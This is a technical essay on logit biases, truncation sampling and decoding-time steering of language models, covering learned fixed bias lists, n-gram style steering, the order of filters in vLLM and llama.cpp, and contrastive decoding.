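People regularly use words that a model considers unlikely. In the texts that Garcés Arias and colleagues examined, the writer's token had a median rank of 1 or 2 but a mean rank between 50 and 155, because a minority of the chosen tokens ranked very low. Cutoffs excluded a larger share of content words, such as nouns, than of function words, such as "the". If each token independently had an 8 percent chance of exclusion, as with top-p at 0.9, only about 19 percent of 20-token human passages would contain no excluded tokens. The real figure could differ, since excluded words may cluster.

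Some cutoffs remove good tokens. Hewitt and colleagues found that GPT-2 gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96 when a document starts with "Donald", so a top-p of 0.95 excludes every other surname. A minimum probability avoids this. In all five models that Garcés Arias and colleagues tested, it could exclude fewer human-written tokens than a top-p of 0.9 while keeping fewer candidates. For Falcon2-11B, it excluded 6.2 percent of human-written tokens and kept an average of 39 candidates, compared with 10.1 percent and 53 candidates for top-p.

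Stricter rules come close to greedy decoding. Tan, Wu and Howard (2025), in *p-less Sampling*, keep only tokens whose probability is at least the sum of the squared probabilities, which is the chance that two independent draws produce the same token. For the toy vocabulary with probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, that sum is about 0.51, so only the first token remains. Tan and colleagues report that their rule preserves accuracy at high temperatures, where top-p and min-p admit many more unlikely tokens. Raters also preferred the stories it produced, so a strict cutoff doesn't always make creative writing worse.

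Truncation also redistributes the removed probability among the remaining tokens. *Breaking the Likelihood Trap* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that this can make a model overuse high-probability words, whose probabilities are not well calibrated either.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues estimated how much variety ordinary cutoffs lose by sampling the first two tokens only from those they had labelled valid, however low their rank, and then letting the model continue normally. The resulting texts scored 0.40 on a measure of how much they differ in meaning, compared with 0.33 for the best top-k setting, 0.29 for min-p and 0.25 for top-p. Each score had a spread of ±0.12 to 0.15, so the ranking is only suggestive.

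A token sometimes has a low probability only because many others would work equally well. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) examined the unlikely tokens in models' reasoning and found many interchangeable openers, such as "Okay" and "Alright", alongside words that signal confusion, such as "messed" and "misunderstood". Swapping one opener for another doesn't affect the argument that follows, but a cutoff based on probability alone doesn't separate these openers from the words that signal confusion.

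## Can one fixed bias be right in every context?

A fixed bias stays the same throughout a text, even though a token that suits one point can be wrong at another. Cohen and colleagues, who learned a fixed list of biases from scored answers, first worked out the best bias for each step, then examined how much a developer loses by using one list throughout.

### The ideal correction

Their goal is to raise the average reward of the model's answers while keeping the steered model close to the base model. The reward r is any numerical score for a complete answer. Staying close matters because, as *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) explains, a model that moves far from its base version is likely to get worse in other ways.

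The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two models are. It is the average, over texts from the steered model, of the logarithm of the steered model's probability for the text divided by the base model's. It is zero when the models are identical. The steered model should then maximize

average reward − τ · KL divergence

where τ is a positive number that sets the price of moving away from the base model. The best distribution over complete texts y multiplies each base probability by a factor that grows with the reward:

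p′(y) = p(y)·e^(r(y)/τ) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If correct answers score 1, wrong ones score 0 and τ is 0.5, the probability of each correct answer relative to each wrong one is multiplied by e², or about 7.4.

A program picks one token at a time, so it needs a probability for each next token v. That probability comes from adding up p′(y) over all complete texts that begin with the preceding text followed by v. The base model's probability for each of these texts is a product of three factors: the probability of the preceding text, the probability of v after it, and the probability of the rest. The first factor is the same for every candidate token and cancels. The second doesn't depend on the rest of the text, so it moves outside the sum. What remains is W(v), the average of e^(r/τ) over the continuations that the base model would write after v:

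p′(v) = p(v)·W(v) / Σ p(u)·W(u)

Multiplying a token's probability by W(v) before rescaling is the same as adding ln W(v) to its logit. The ideal bias for a token v is therefore ln W(v), the logarithm of the average exponentiated reward of the continuations that begin with v. Those continuations depend on the preceding text, so the ideal bias can change at every step.

*Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (2024) derives the same result for segments of several tokens, and *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) uses a token-level version. Both rely on a value function, which estimates the future reward of a partial text. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* also uses one, but averages the reward itself rather than its exponential.

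Evaluating candidates at every step takes extra computation and usually requires access to the logits. In *Logits are All We Need to Adapt Closed Models*, Hiranandani, Wu and colleagues (2025) propose using a small amount of task data to learn how to reweight token probabilities, but they note that many commercial models don't expose their logits. A fixed list is easier to use, since a developer can send it with a request to any model that accepts logit biases.

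### When one list is enough

A fixed bias δ(v) matches the ideal correction if, at every step,

ln W(v) = δ(v) + c

Here c may change with the preceding text, but it must be the same for every token, so it doesn't affect the probabilities. For example, a harder question might halve the chance of a correct answer after every possible token. This would subtract ln 2 from every ideal bias and leave the probabilities unchanged. The fixed list fails when a new context changes the differences between the tokens' ideal biases.

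Cohen and colleagues expect those differences to be fairly stable for formatting, ending an answer and controlling its length. A fixed list can't encode which theorem a problem needs or which number is correct.

Even ending an answer depends on context. In their accuracy experiments, a correct answer has a weight e^(r/τ) of 1 and a wrong answer has a weight of 0, so W(v) is simply the chance of a correct answer after token v. The following invented figures compare the token that ends an answer with all other tokens, treated as a single alternative:

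| Position | Chance of a correct answer after stopping | Chance after continuing | Ideal bias on stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the final answer | 0.9 | 0.3 | +1.1 |
| Mid-sentence, before the answer | 0.001 | 0.4 | −6.0 |

In this example, if the model continues after the final answer, it may start a new question, and the checking program may read the wrong result.

Suppose a developer chooses a fixed bias of 1.1, which triples the odds of stopping. If the base model gives the stop token a probability of 0.4 after the final answer and 0.0001 at each earlier step, the bias raises these to 0.67 and 0.0003. Greedy decoding now stops after the final answer, which it didn't do before, and still never stops early. Sampling also stops more often in the right place, but the chance of cutting off the answer within the preceding 200 tokens rises from 2 to nearly 6 percent. The ideal correction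 would reduce that chance to about 0.005 percent. A developer who tested the fixed bias only with greedy decoding would see the improvement after the final answer but not the increase in early stops under sampling.

### How much a mismatch can cost

Cohen and colleagues prove a lower limit on the improvement in average reward over the base model:

gain ≥ (V/R)·(1 − e^(−R/τ)) − R·ε·√(T/8)

The rewards lie between 0 and R. V is the variance of the rewards among the base model's answers to the same question, averaged over questions. Here T is the number of tokens in the answer, not the temperature. The mismatch ε is an upper bound on the distance between the fixed list and the ideal correction at any step the model can reach. The distance at one step is the square root of the sum, over the whole vocabulary, of (ideal value − list value − c)², where the constant c is chosen to make the distance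 as small as possible.

The first term is a minimum gain for the ideal correction. If all the base model's answers to a question earn the same reward, V is zero and there are no better answers to steer towards. The second term limits the loss from replacing the ideal correction with a fixed list.

A mismatch of ε makes the KL divergence between the two models at most ε²/4 at a single step, and so at most Tε²/4 over T steps. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any outcome then differs between the models by at most the square root of half that total, which is ε√(T/8). Since no reward exceeds R, the average rewards differ by at most Rε√(T/8).

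The possible loss therefore grows with the square root of the length, because every extra token can depart from the ideal distribution. A text four times as long doubles the error term. The actual loss may be much smaller, and it can never exceed R.

In practice the bound guarantees very little. With a reward of 0 or 1, the largest possible V (0.25), and a τ of 1, the first term is about 0.158. For a 200-token answer the error term is 5ε, so the bound guarantees an improvement only if ε is below about 0.032. But ε combines errors over the whole vocabulary, including tokens the model almost never uses. In a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the size of Llama's, errors of 0.01 up for half the tokens and 0.01 down for the other half would make ε about 3.6. The accuracy experiments also fall outside the theorem as stated, because they give wrong answers a reward of minus infinity rather than a value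 between 0 and R.

Cohen and colleagues proved their theorem for sampling at a temperature of 1 but ran their accuracy tests with greedy decoding. The theorem compares average rewards over texts drawn from each model's full distribution, whereas greedy decoding produces one text per question.

### Estimating the list from sampled answers

A fixed list can hold only one number per token, so Cohen and colleagues average W(v) over many contexts and take the logarithm. Computing these averages directly would mean inserting each token at random positions in the base model's answers and letting the model continue. That would take far too long with a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, so they estimate the averages from ordinary sampled answers.

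For MATH, a set of math problems, they sampled 64 answers per training problem and 128 positions from each answer. At each position, the program divides the answer's weight, e^(r/τ), by the base model's probability for the token there and adds the result to that token's tally. It then divides each tally by the total number of positions. Dividing by the probability corrects for how often the base model chooses each token. A token with probability 0.1 appears one time in ten, so each appearance counts ten times.

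This estimate is correct on average but unreliable for rare tokens. Suppose the program samples a million independent positions and half the answers are correct whichever token appears, so the true value is 0.5 for every token. A token that always has a probability of 0.5 appears about 500,000 times, and its estimate will usually be within 0.002 of the true value. A token with a probability of one in a million appears about once, and each appearance is weighted by a million. There is a 61 percent chance that it never appears in a correct answer, which makes its estimate 0. If it appears in one correct answer, the estimate is 1, and if it appears in two, the estimate is 2, which is impossible for a probability.

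Cohen and colleagues add a smoothing constant to limit such errors and to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. But smoothing can't make up for missing evidence, and the sampled positions covered only 28.5 percent of the vocabulary.

Perfect estimates wouldn't make one fixed bias right in every context either. In the stop-token example, if one position in 100 comes after the final answer, averaging gives stopping a bias of about −3.7 relative to continuing. If half the positions come after the final answer, the bias is about +0.25. The sign of the fixed bias changes even though the ideal bias in each context stays the same. This may help explain why the learned list strongly promotes stop markers. Llama's answers to MATH problems averaged 941 tokens with a limit of 1,024, and Cohen and colleagues observed that base models tend to run past the answer into text resembling the rest of a web page.

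The list also promotes tokens with no clear use in a solution, such as "Personal", "User" and the number 453. Cohen and colleagues call such mistakes "often inert in practice".

Their own analysis qualifies this. It scores each token by how much the list changes its log probability at the points where the biased model generated it, so a token the model never generated scores zero. "Personal" and "User" have positive scores, so the biased model must have generated each of them at least once. The score doesn't measure whether they harmed the answers. It also can't detect a mistaken bias on any of the 122,517 tokens the model never generated, although some of those might appear in a larger sample.

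### What the list achieved under greedy decoding

The learned list improved accuracy on MATH and on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals:

| Model | MATH, 5,000 questions | GPQA, 45 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30.30% ± 1.26 | 22.20% ± 13.33 |
| With the learned list | 33.14% ± 1.30 | 28.90% ± 13.33 |

The MATH gain is 142 more correct answers, and the two intervals don't overlap. The GPQA gain looks larger, but it is a rise from 10 to 13 correct answers out of 45, which could easily be chance.

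Cohen and colleagues also trained the model with LoRA, a fine-tuning method that learns a small set of additional weights. They trained about ten million weights, compared with about 128,000 numbers in the fixed list. Fine-tuning can change how the model responds to each context, and they report that it still performed better than the list. On GPQA, however, the fine-tuned model answered only one more question correctly than the model using the list.

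The contrast is much clearer when the reward favours short answers. These are the average answer lengths on MATH, in tokens:

| Model | Base model | With the learned list | With LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-9B | 316 | 299 | 6 |
| Llama-8B | 941 | 864 | 466 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1,018 | 1,018 | 276 |

The list shortened Gemma's answers by 5 percent and Llama's by 8 percent. Qwen's stayed close to the 1,024-token limit. These settings were chosen to keep accuracy near the base model's. Lowering τ for stronger compression eventually made Llama stop too early and lose accuracy. The list learned for short answers also penalizes "Check", which often introduces a verification step. Removing that step saves tokens when the answer is right, but it also removes a chance to catch a mistake.

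All of these accuracy and length results come from greedy decoding, so it is unknown whether the gains survive sampling and whether the spurious tokens still have no effect. As an invented example, suppose these tokens had a combined probability of one in 100,000 at each step and the list added a bias of 3 to each. Sampling would then draw at least one of them in about 17 percent of 941-token answers, compared with about 1 percent without the bias. A simple experiment could test this by running the same list at a temperature of 1, counting the rare promoted tokens, and comparing the accuracy.

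### Fixed corrections beyond greedy decoding

A closely related method has worked under sampling. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained a single vector to add to the model's hidden state after its last layer. The model computes its logits from that state, so the vector acts much like a fixed logit bias. The match isn't exact, because the model rescales the state before computing the logits.

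The vector was trained and tested on mathematics problems at a temperature of 1. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it closed more than half the accuracy gap between the base model and full training, so a fixed correction can improve accuracy under sampling.

However, most of the vector's effect came from promoting "To" as the first token of the answer. When Sinii and colleagues removed the vector and instead added "To" to the end of each prompt, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points under both greedy decoding and sampling, about three quarters of the vector's gain. In a Llama model, the vector mainly promoted "Step" as the first token. Adding "Step" to the prompt worked better than the vector under greedy decoding, plausibly because the vector also disturbed later steps.

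The training method may matter as much as the form of the correction. Sinii and colleagues repeatedly sampled answers from the model with the current vector applied and adjusted the vector according to the rewards those answers received, so training could correct a vector that promoted a harmful token often enough to lower the reward. Cohen and colleagues estimate their list from the unbiased model's answers, so the estimate doesn't account for errors that the finished list causes.

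Changing a bias over the course of an answer can also help. In *CyclicReflex*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied words such as "wait" and "but", which reasoning models use when they reconsider a step. A constant penalty on these words improved accuracy on hard problems but reduced it on easy and medium ones. However, they grouped the problems by difficulty using the length and wording of the model's own unsteered answers, so a second unsteered run might also do better on the "hard" group and worse on the "easy" one because the first run's luck wouldn't repeat.

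Fan and colleagues replaced the constant penalty with a bias that rises and falls in a regular wave, alternately promoting and discouraging the same words. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on the 500 MATH500 problems was 83 percent without a bias, 83 percent with the constant penalty and 85 percent with the wave. On the 2024 AIME competition, its accuracy was 42, 47 and 53 percent, respectively, but AIME has only 30 problems, so the gap between the constant penalty and the wave is about two problems.

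The wave depends only on position in the answer, so it boosts "wait" at the same points whether the preceding step is right or wrong. An n-gram bias depends on the last few tokens, so it is closer to the ideal correction, but it still doesn't use most of the preceding text.

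## What happened when an n-gram style bias was tested with sampling?

A January 2026 study tested an n-gram style bias built from word sequences in *Don Quixote* and two other collections of text. It ran the whole experiment with greedy decoding and repeated one part with sampling. The steered text deteriorated under both methods. Scores were worse with sampling, but that isn't evidence that sampling made the bias itself more harmful. Judging by the study's equation, the bias also appears to have favoured the wrong tokens.

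### From word counts to a bias

An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive tokens. To build a trigram table, a program counts how often each token follows each pair of tokens in a corpus. If "said the" occurs 200 times and "knight" follows it 30 times, the table gives "knight" a probability of 0.15 after "said the". A bigram table uses only one preceding token, and a unigram table records how often each token occurs in the corpus.

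The study combined the three tables and added the result to the model's logits:

z′(v) = z(v) + λ · Σ w(n) · log P(n, v)

P(n, v) is the probability the n-gram table gives token v in the current context, and w(n) is that table's weight. The sum covers each table with an entry matching the context. The steering strength λ runs from 0, which leaves the model unchanged, to 1.

The model was TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, *TinyLlama*, 2024). It is weak even for its size in some respects. Its first version scored 25.3 percent on a broad four-choice exam, where guessing would give 25 percent.

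The three style corpora were *Don Quixote*, news headlines from CNN and the Daily Mail, and abstracts of scientific papers. For each corpus and strength, the model continued 20 prompts for up to 256 tokens. The study measured two kinds of perplexity. Style perplexity scores the text with the n-gram tables, so a low value means the text resembles the corpus. Base perplexity scores it with TinyLlama and is a rough measure of fluency. The study also recorded how far the bias moved the model's probabilities and how many generated tokens occur in the corpus.

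### One setting that helped

Only one setting, *Don Quixote* with a λ of 0.1, improved both measures compared with the unsteered model, lowering style perplexity by 24.7 percent and base perplexity by 51.4 percent. For the headlines and abstracts, no positive λ gave a better trade-off than the unsteered model. At higher values of λ, the study reports extreme perplexities and incoherent text.

The 51.4 percent fall in base perplexity is odd, because greedy decoding already picks TinyLlama's most likely token at every step. Wherever the bias changes the choice, it must replace that token with a less likely one. The fall must therefore come from later steps, where the new text is easier to predict. The text may be easier to predict because it is simpler or because it is repetitive.

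The study prints one continuation for several strengths, all from the *Don Quixote* experiment and all starting with "I still remember the moment when everything began to change":

| Setting | Style perplexity | Base perplexity | What the text contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 784.1 | 1.9 | A friend visits the sad narrator |
| λ = 0.2 | 646.0 | 2.1 | The narrator finds a rose |
| λ = 0.4 | 392.6 | 1.4 | A loop about rain, salt and waves |
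| λ = 0.6 | 2,632.4 | 1.7 | A screenplay that repeats "You're welcome" |
| λ = 0.8 | 5,077.8 | 2.1 | A screenplay in which Jane's husband keeps answering |
| λ = 1 | 6,826.5 | 2.9 | A screenplay about a mother who chokes |
| Prompt only | 172.4 | 2.1 | A knight in a white cloak appears |

None of the steered texts sounds like Cervantes. The looping text at λ = 0.4 has the lowest style perplexity of them, so repetition improved the score on this prompt. The text at λ = 1 has by far the highest style perplexity, but its sentences are grammatical and its melodramatic story is easy to follow.

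The base perplexities in the table are all very low, between 1.4 and 2.9. In an experiment without any bias, Holtzman and colleagues measured 12.38 for human writing and 1.50 for greedy text, using GPT-2 Large as both generator and scorer. About 74 percent of their greedy texts ended in a repetitive loop, compared with 0.28 percent of the human ones. Perplexities from different models aren't directly comparable, but the low base perplexities here don't indicate good text.

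The study found that prompting generally beat the bias and that LoRA fine-tuning was substantially stronger overall. Adding an instruction to write in the style of Cervantes produced the knight in the last row, with a style perplexity less than half that of any steered sample. Narrow best settings also occur without n-gram tables. An and colleagues saw accuracy fall on both sides of one value.

### What sampling changed

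For the scientific abstracts, the study repeated the experiment with a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9. Its introduction claims that sampling "reveals brittleness", while its results section describes the trends under sampling as mirroring those under greedy decoding. These are the mean style perplexities as λ increased:

| Decoding method | From | To | Increase | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
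| Greedy | 5,631 | over 110,000 | over 104,000 | about 20 |
| Sampling | 42,400 | 178,000 | about 136,000 | about 4 |

Sampling had higher style perplexity at every strength reported. It started about 7.5 times higher, so a large part of the difference was there before the bias grew strong.

The claim that sampling makes steering brittle is a claim about an interaction, meaning that the effect of the bias depends on the decoding method. Higher perplexity under sampling can't establish this by itself, because it could be a main effect of decoding, which is a difference between greedy and sampled text that appears regardless of the bias.

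The main effect of the decoding method can be large. In Holtzman and colleagues' experiment, which used no bias, perplexity was 1.50 under greedy decoding, 13.13 with a top-p of 0.95, and 22.73 with sampling from the full distribution. If a bias doubled the first two figures, to 3.00 and 26.26, the gap between them would grow from about 12 points to about 23, even though the bias had the same proportional effect under both methods.

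Whether the study's figures show an interaction depends on how one measures the change. The bias raised perplexity by about 136,000 points under sampling, compared with at least 104,000 under greedy decoding. The relative increase, however, was far larger under greedy decoding, at about twentyfold compared with fourfold under sampling. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, a guide for medical researchers, explains that the presence and size of an interaction depend on whether one uses differences or ratios.

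Ratios are arguably the more natural choice here because perplexity is an exponential. Its logarithm is the average surprise per token, so multiplying perplexity by a fixed factor always adds the same amount of surprise. On that scale, the increase is about 3.0 under greedy decoding and 1.4 under sampling. This doesn't prove that greedy decoding is more fragile, because the sampled text may have had less room to get worse. From the start, its average perplexity exceeded the 32,000 that a model would have if it guessed uniformly among 32,000 tokens. The n-gram scorer's perplexities also have a maximum if it gives every unseen token some minimum probability, as it must to avoid infinite values.

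If a bias improved text under greedy decoding and damaged it under sampling, that interaction would remain under any rescaling that kept the scores in the same order. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times*, a work on psychological measurement, states that a suitable rescaling can remove any interaction in which the lines on a graph don't cross. The study's lines don't cross, since sampling scored worse throughout and perplexity rose under both methods. The bias helped only on *Don Quixote* at λ = 0.1, and the sampling test covered only the abstracts, so it didn't show whether sampling would remove that benefit.

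Averaging raw perplexities also lets a few extreme texts dominate the result. If 19 of the 20 greedy texts had stayed at 5,631 and one had risen to about 2.1 million, the mean would have reached 110,000. The study's means may therefore reflect a few very high values rather than a general rise in perplexity. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* (2026), which addresses the same statistical problem in genetics, warns that outliers can disrupt even interactions that would otherwise hold on every scale. Averaging the logarithms or reporting the median would reduce the influence of outliers.

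Repeated sampling would also help. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) tests a different technique, which changes a model's internal activity rather than its logits. It repeats a greedy experiment at a temperature of 0.8, with five samples per prompt at each of several strengths, and bases its error bars on the variation between the five runs. The same design could directly measure the interaction between the n-gram bias and the decoding method by comparing each prompt's change in log perplexity under greedy decoding and under sampling.

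Even then, perplexity wouldn't test whether sampling causes trouble by drawing boosted tokens from the tail. A program could help test this by logging each drawn token with its probability before and after the bias. The study has no such record, so we can't distinguish texts that failed after an unlikely draw from texts in which the bias had already made a different token the most probable. The top-p setting also complicates this, because sampling could draw a boosted token only if it passed the 0.9 cutoff.

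### Which tokens the formula boosts

Judging from the published equation, the bias may have a more basic problem, though the program that ran the experiment may have worked differently.

A probability is at most 1, so its logarithm is never positive. With positive weights, the equation lowers the logit of any token that a table lists, unless that token's probability is exactly 1. It doesn't change the logits of unlisted tokens. Since only the differences between biases matter, the unlisted tokens become more likely.

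Suppose λ is 1, only the trigram table applies, and its weight is 0.6. These are the resulting changes:

| Token's probability in the table | Change in logit | Odds against an unlisted token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.4 | multiplied by 0.66 |
| 0.1 | −1.4 | multiplied by 0.25 |
| 0.01 | −2.8 | multiplied by 0.06 |
| 0.001 | −4.1 | multiplied by 0.02 |
| Not listed | 0 | unchanged |

The table ranks the listed tokens sensibly, penalizing those that are common in the corpus less than rare ones. But a word that Cervantes used 1% of the time after a given phrase loses 2.8 logits relative to a word he never used there. A token that appears in all three tables receives three penalties.

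Giving each unlisted token a small probability, such as one in a million, would fix this. Under the same assumptions, the unlisted tokens would lose about 8.3 logits. The token at 0.01 would then gain about 5.5 logits relative to them, which would multiply its odds against them by about 250. Whether the equation has the intended effect or the opposite one therefore depends on how the program treats unlisted tokens, a detail that a description can easily omit.

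The study's own results fit the opposite of a bias towards headline words. On the news corpus, such a bias should have raised the unigram overlap, which tracks how much of the generated vocabulary the corpus shares, but the overlap fell from 0.826 to 0.454 as steering grew stronger. A general collapse into strange text could also lower the overlap, but a collapse caused by too many headline words should raise it.

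The printed samples suggest the same thing. At a λ of 0.6 and above, the *Don Quixote* bias produced screenplays set in a kitchen, with modern names and a phone call. One might expect this from a bias that penalizes the vocabulary of a seventeenth-century novel. The samples are weak evidence on their own, because they all continue the same opening sentence and a small model may write a screenplay for other reasons.

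A reversed bias can also explain why a very small λ might help. A long novel contains most of the common words of the language, so at most steps the main candidates all appear in its unigram table, and the bias lowers the logits of the frequent ones least. Suppose the unigram weight is 1, a common word has a unigram probability of 0.05, and a rarer word has one of 0.0001. With λ at 0.1, their logits fall by 0.3 and 0.9. The common word gains on the rarer one, as intended, and neither falls far relative to unlisted tokens. With λ at 1, their logits fall by 3.0 and 9.2, and an unlisted token that was far behind can overtake them both.

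The study instead attributes the failures at high λ to the tables boosting words that fit the last two tokens but not the wider context. N-grams do have this weakness, and it would also affect a correct version of the method. But if the program followed the published equation, the experiment mostly tested what happens when a model avoids the words of a corpus. The model's collapse would then not show how far a developer can safely promote those words.

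### A bias that raises the listed tokens

*Transferring Extreme Subword Style Using Ngram Model-Based Logit Scaling* (Messner and Lippincott, 2025) tests an earlier n-gram method that uses the opposite sign, running every setting under both greedy decoding and sampling. Messner and Lippincott wanted models to imitate the spelling of dialect in nineteenth-century American fiction. Their program adds −f / log P to a listed token's logit, where f is the strength and P is the token's probability. The result is positive because the logarithm is negative. With f at 1 and natural logarithms, a token with a probability of 0.01 gains 0.2 logits, one at 0.5 gains 1.4, and one at 0.9 gains 9.5. The bias is therefore weak unless the corpus strongly favours a particular continuation.

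They used tables of up to four tokens and 50 story prompts. GPT-2 Large scored the results. Unlike most researchers, Messner and Lippincott treat a rise in perplexity as progress, because dialect spelling is itself hard for GPT-2 to predict. They aim for the perplexity of the original fiction. These are the results for Mistral-7B, an open model, with an f of 1 for every table except the unigram one:

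| Source of the style | Original text | Greedy, without and with bias | Sampling, without and with bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncle Remus's dialogue | 128.68 | 14.10, 37.73 | 17.25, 108.04 |
| Almira Todd's dialogue | 49.88 | 14.10, 42.59 | 17.17, 80.32 |
| Julius McAdoo's dialogue | 166.51 | 14.10, 82.43 | 17.06, 140.28 |
| Full text of *Uncle Remus* | 106.54 | 14.10, 54.10 | 17.43, 99.95 |
| *Mr. Dooley* stories | 110.03 | 14.10, 70.08 | 18.05, 119.28 |

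The unsteered texts have similar perplexities, about 14 and 17, so the main effect of sampling is small. The bias multiplies perplexity by 2.7 to 5.8 under greedy decoding and by 4.7 to 8.2 under sampling. For all five sources, the rise is larger under sampling, whether measured as a difference or a ratio. This is much better evidence of an interaction than the TinyLlama figures, although the lines still don't cross and a more unusual scale could remove the interaction.

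The columns for a second measure in the same tables appear to be mislabeled. Without a bias, that measure should equal the perplexity of the original text, but the Remus column contains Julius's value and the Julius column contains Todd's. Even if the same mistake affected the perplexities of the sampled texts, the rise would still be larger under sampling for every source.

The larger rise under sampling is consistent with how greedy decoding selects tokens. A moderate boost can leave the dialect spelling less likely than the top token, in which case sampling can still select it but greedy decoding can't. The rise also depended on the model. With the same settings for Remus's dialogue, Llama 3.2, a smaller model from Meta, went only from 14.84 to 54.94 under sampling.

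The results don't show how much of the extra perplexity under sampling comes from dialect and how much from nonsense. One sampled story uses plausible spellings such as "wuz" and "w'en", but it also twice describes its hero as "a man in dis settlement w'en he wuz". Messner and Lippincott's second measure is meant to guard against chaotic output, but it can't detect damage from an unlucky draw because it uses GPT-2 combined with the n-gram tables to score the original fiction rather than the generated text.

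The best strength changed with the decoding method for every mixture. Messner and Lippincott conclude that greedy text never approached its targets, though Todd's mild dialect is nearly an exception. With the settings in the table, greedy decoding reached 42.59, about 7 points below the original, while sampling with the same bias reached 80.32, about 30 points above it. To get near the target under sampling, they had to drop the longer n-grams and rely on the bigram and unigram tables, which gave 47.78 and 50.16.

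## Does limiting the bias to plausible tokens prevent the failure?

A program can keep absurd tokens out of steered text by removing tokens with low probability under the base model before it adds the bias. If it adds the bias first, a boosted token can pass a filter that would otherwise have removed it. Two widely used programs for running language models add the bias first, while several published steering methods filter first. Those methods produce readable text under sampling, but a strong bias can still favour the wrong plausible token.

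### Filtering before or after the bias

In an invented example, the base model gives four suitable tokens, A, B, C and D, probabilities of 0.50, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.06. An odd token, X, has 0.004, and many other tokens each have a small part of the remaining 0.036. The program uses min-p with a fraction of 0.1, so it keeps tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's probability, here 0.05. A developer adds a bias of 3 to X, which multiplies its odds by about 20.

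If min-p runs first, it removes X, and the bias has nothing to act on. If the bias comes first, X's weight rises from 0.004 to about 0.080. That is 16 percent of A's weight, so X passes. The order of the steps gives these results:

| Steps | Tokens that remain | Chance of drawing X |
|---|---|---|
| No bias, no filter | All | 0.4% |
| Bias, no filter | All | 7.5% |
| Min-p, then bias | A, B, C, D | 0% |
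| Bias, then min-p | A, B, C, D, X | 7.7% |
| Bias, then top-k with k = 4 | A, B, C, X | 8.2% |

Filtering after the bias makes X slightly more likely than it would be with no filter, because min-p removes the tokens that each have little probability, and X gets part of the probability they held. With top-k, X also takes the place of D, a suitable token, among the tokens kept.

A filter applied after the bias does block X when the boost is small. X passes only when its weight reaches a tenth of A's, which requires a bias of ln(0.05 / 0.004), or about 2.53. A developer who raises the bias gradually could therefore find that X is never drawn just below that value but is drawn about 5 percent of the time just above it.

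Filtering after the bias can also remove good tokens. If the developer adds 3 to A instead of X, A's weight rises to about 10. B, C and D are all below a tenth of that, so min-p keeps only A. If min-p ran before the bias, sampling would still draw B, C or D about 4 percent of the time.

### The order in vLLM and llama.cpp

According to its documentation, version 0.17.0 of vLLM, an open-source program that runs language models on servers, adds the logit bias first, then applies penalties for repeated tokens, divides by the temperature, applies min-p, and finally applies top-k and top-p. All the truncation comes after the bias, so X would pass.

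Another open-source program, llama.cpp, which many people use to run models on their own computers, also applies the logit bias first. According to Ewerlof's *Sampling args in llama-server*, its server program then by default applies repetition penalties, followed by several filters, including top-k, top-p and min-p, and then temperature. Users can reorder these later steps, but the logit bias isn't on the list, so this doesn't put a filter ahead of it.

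Both programs add the bias before the temperature. They differ in whether the temperature comes before or after truncation, and this can decide whether X passes. The following figures use the same invented step, with min-p as the only filter:

| Temperature | Bias on X | Chance of X, vLLM's order | Chance of X, llama.cpp's default order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 0% | 1.9% |
| 1 | 3 | 7.7% | 7.7% |
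| 1.5 | 2 | 6.1% | 0% |

vLLM applies temperature before min-p compares X with A. A temperature of 1.5 flattens the distribution, so X passes more easily, while 0.5 sharpens it and X fails. In llama.cpp, temperature doesn't affect which tokens pass and changes only the probabilities of those that do. A bias that looks safe in one program can therefore let an odd token through in the other, even with identical settings. Other software, such as Hugging Face's Transformers library, may use another order, and updates can change it, so a developer needs to check the installed version.

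Under greedy decoding, a late filter makes no difference. vLLM's *Logits Processors* explains that min-p never changes which token has the highest logit, so vLLM can skip it when every request in a batch uses greedy decoding. A logit bias can change the greedy choice, according to a comment in vLLM's code. An early filter therefore matters under both greedy decoding and sampling. With a bias of 5, X's weight would be about 0.59, and greedy decoding would pick it over A unless the filter had already removed it.

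A developer who wants an early filter in vLLM can write a custom processor, which is code that changes the logits. It would remove the tokens below the cutoff and then add the bias to the rest. The developer would also have to mark the processor as able to change the top token, or vLLM could skip it under greedy decoding.

### Why a ratio of probabilities needs a cutoff

An early filter matters even more when the bias comes from comparing two models. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, compared a large "expert" model with a small "amateur" from the same family. Small models repeat themselves and drift off topic more often than large ones, so a token that the expert favours much more than the amateur should be a good choice. They scored each token by

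score(v) = ln p_expert(v) − ln p_amateur(v)

The score depends only on the ratio of the expert's probability to the amateur's. In one of the paper's examples, "1961" is a sensible continuation, and the expert gives it a probability of 0.1. "NetMessage" makes no sense there, and the expert gives it a probability of only 3 × 10⁻⁹. But the amateur gives it 8 × 10⁻¹⁴, so the ratio is about 37,500 and "NetMessage" gets the highest score of all, 10.6.

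The score can also undervalue an obvious choice. The vocabulary splits "unicorn" into "unic" and "orn", and after "unic" both models give "orn" a probability of about 0.99. The ratio is almost exactly 1, so the score is only 0.0006, and many bad continuations score higher.

Li and colleagues fixed both problems with a plausibility constraint, which keeps a token only if

p_expert(v) ≥ β · p_expert(top)

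They set β to 0.1, so a token's probability must be at least a tenth of the top token's. Min-p makes the same comparison, but this version uses the expert's own probabilities and applies the cutoff before the program computes the score. In the "1961" example, the top token has a probability of at least 0.1, so the cutoff is at least 0.01, and "NetMessage" falls below it by a factor of more than three million. After "unic", only "orn" passes the cutoff.

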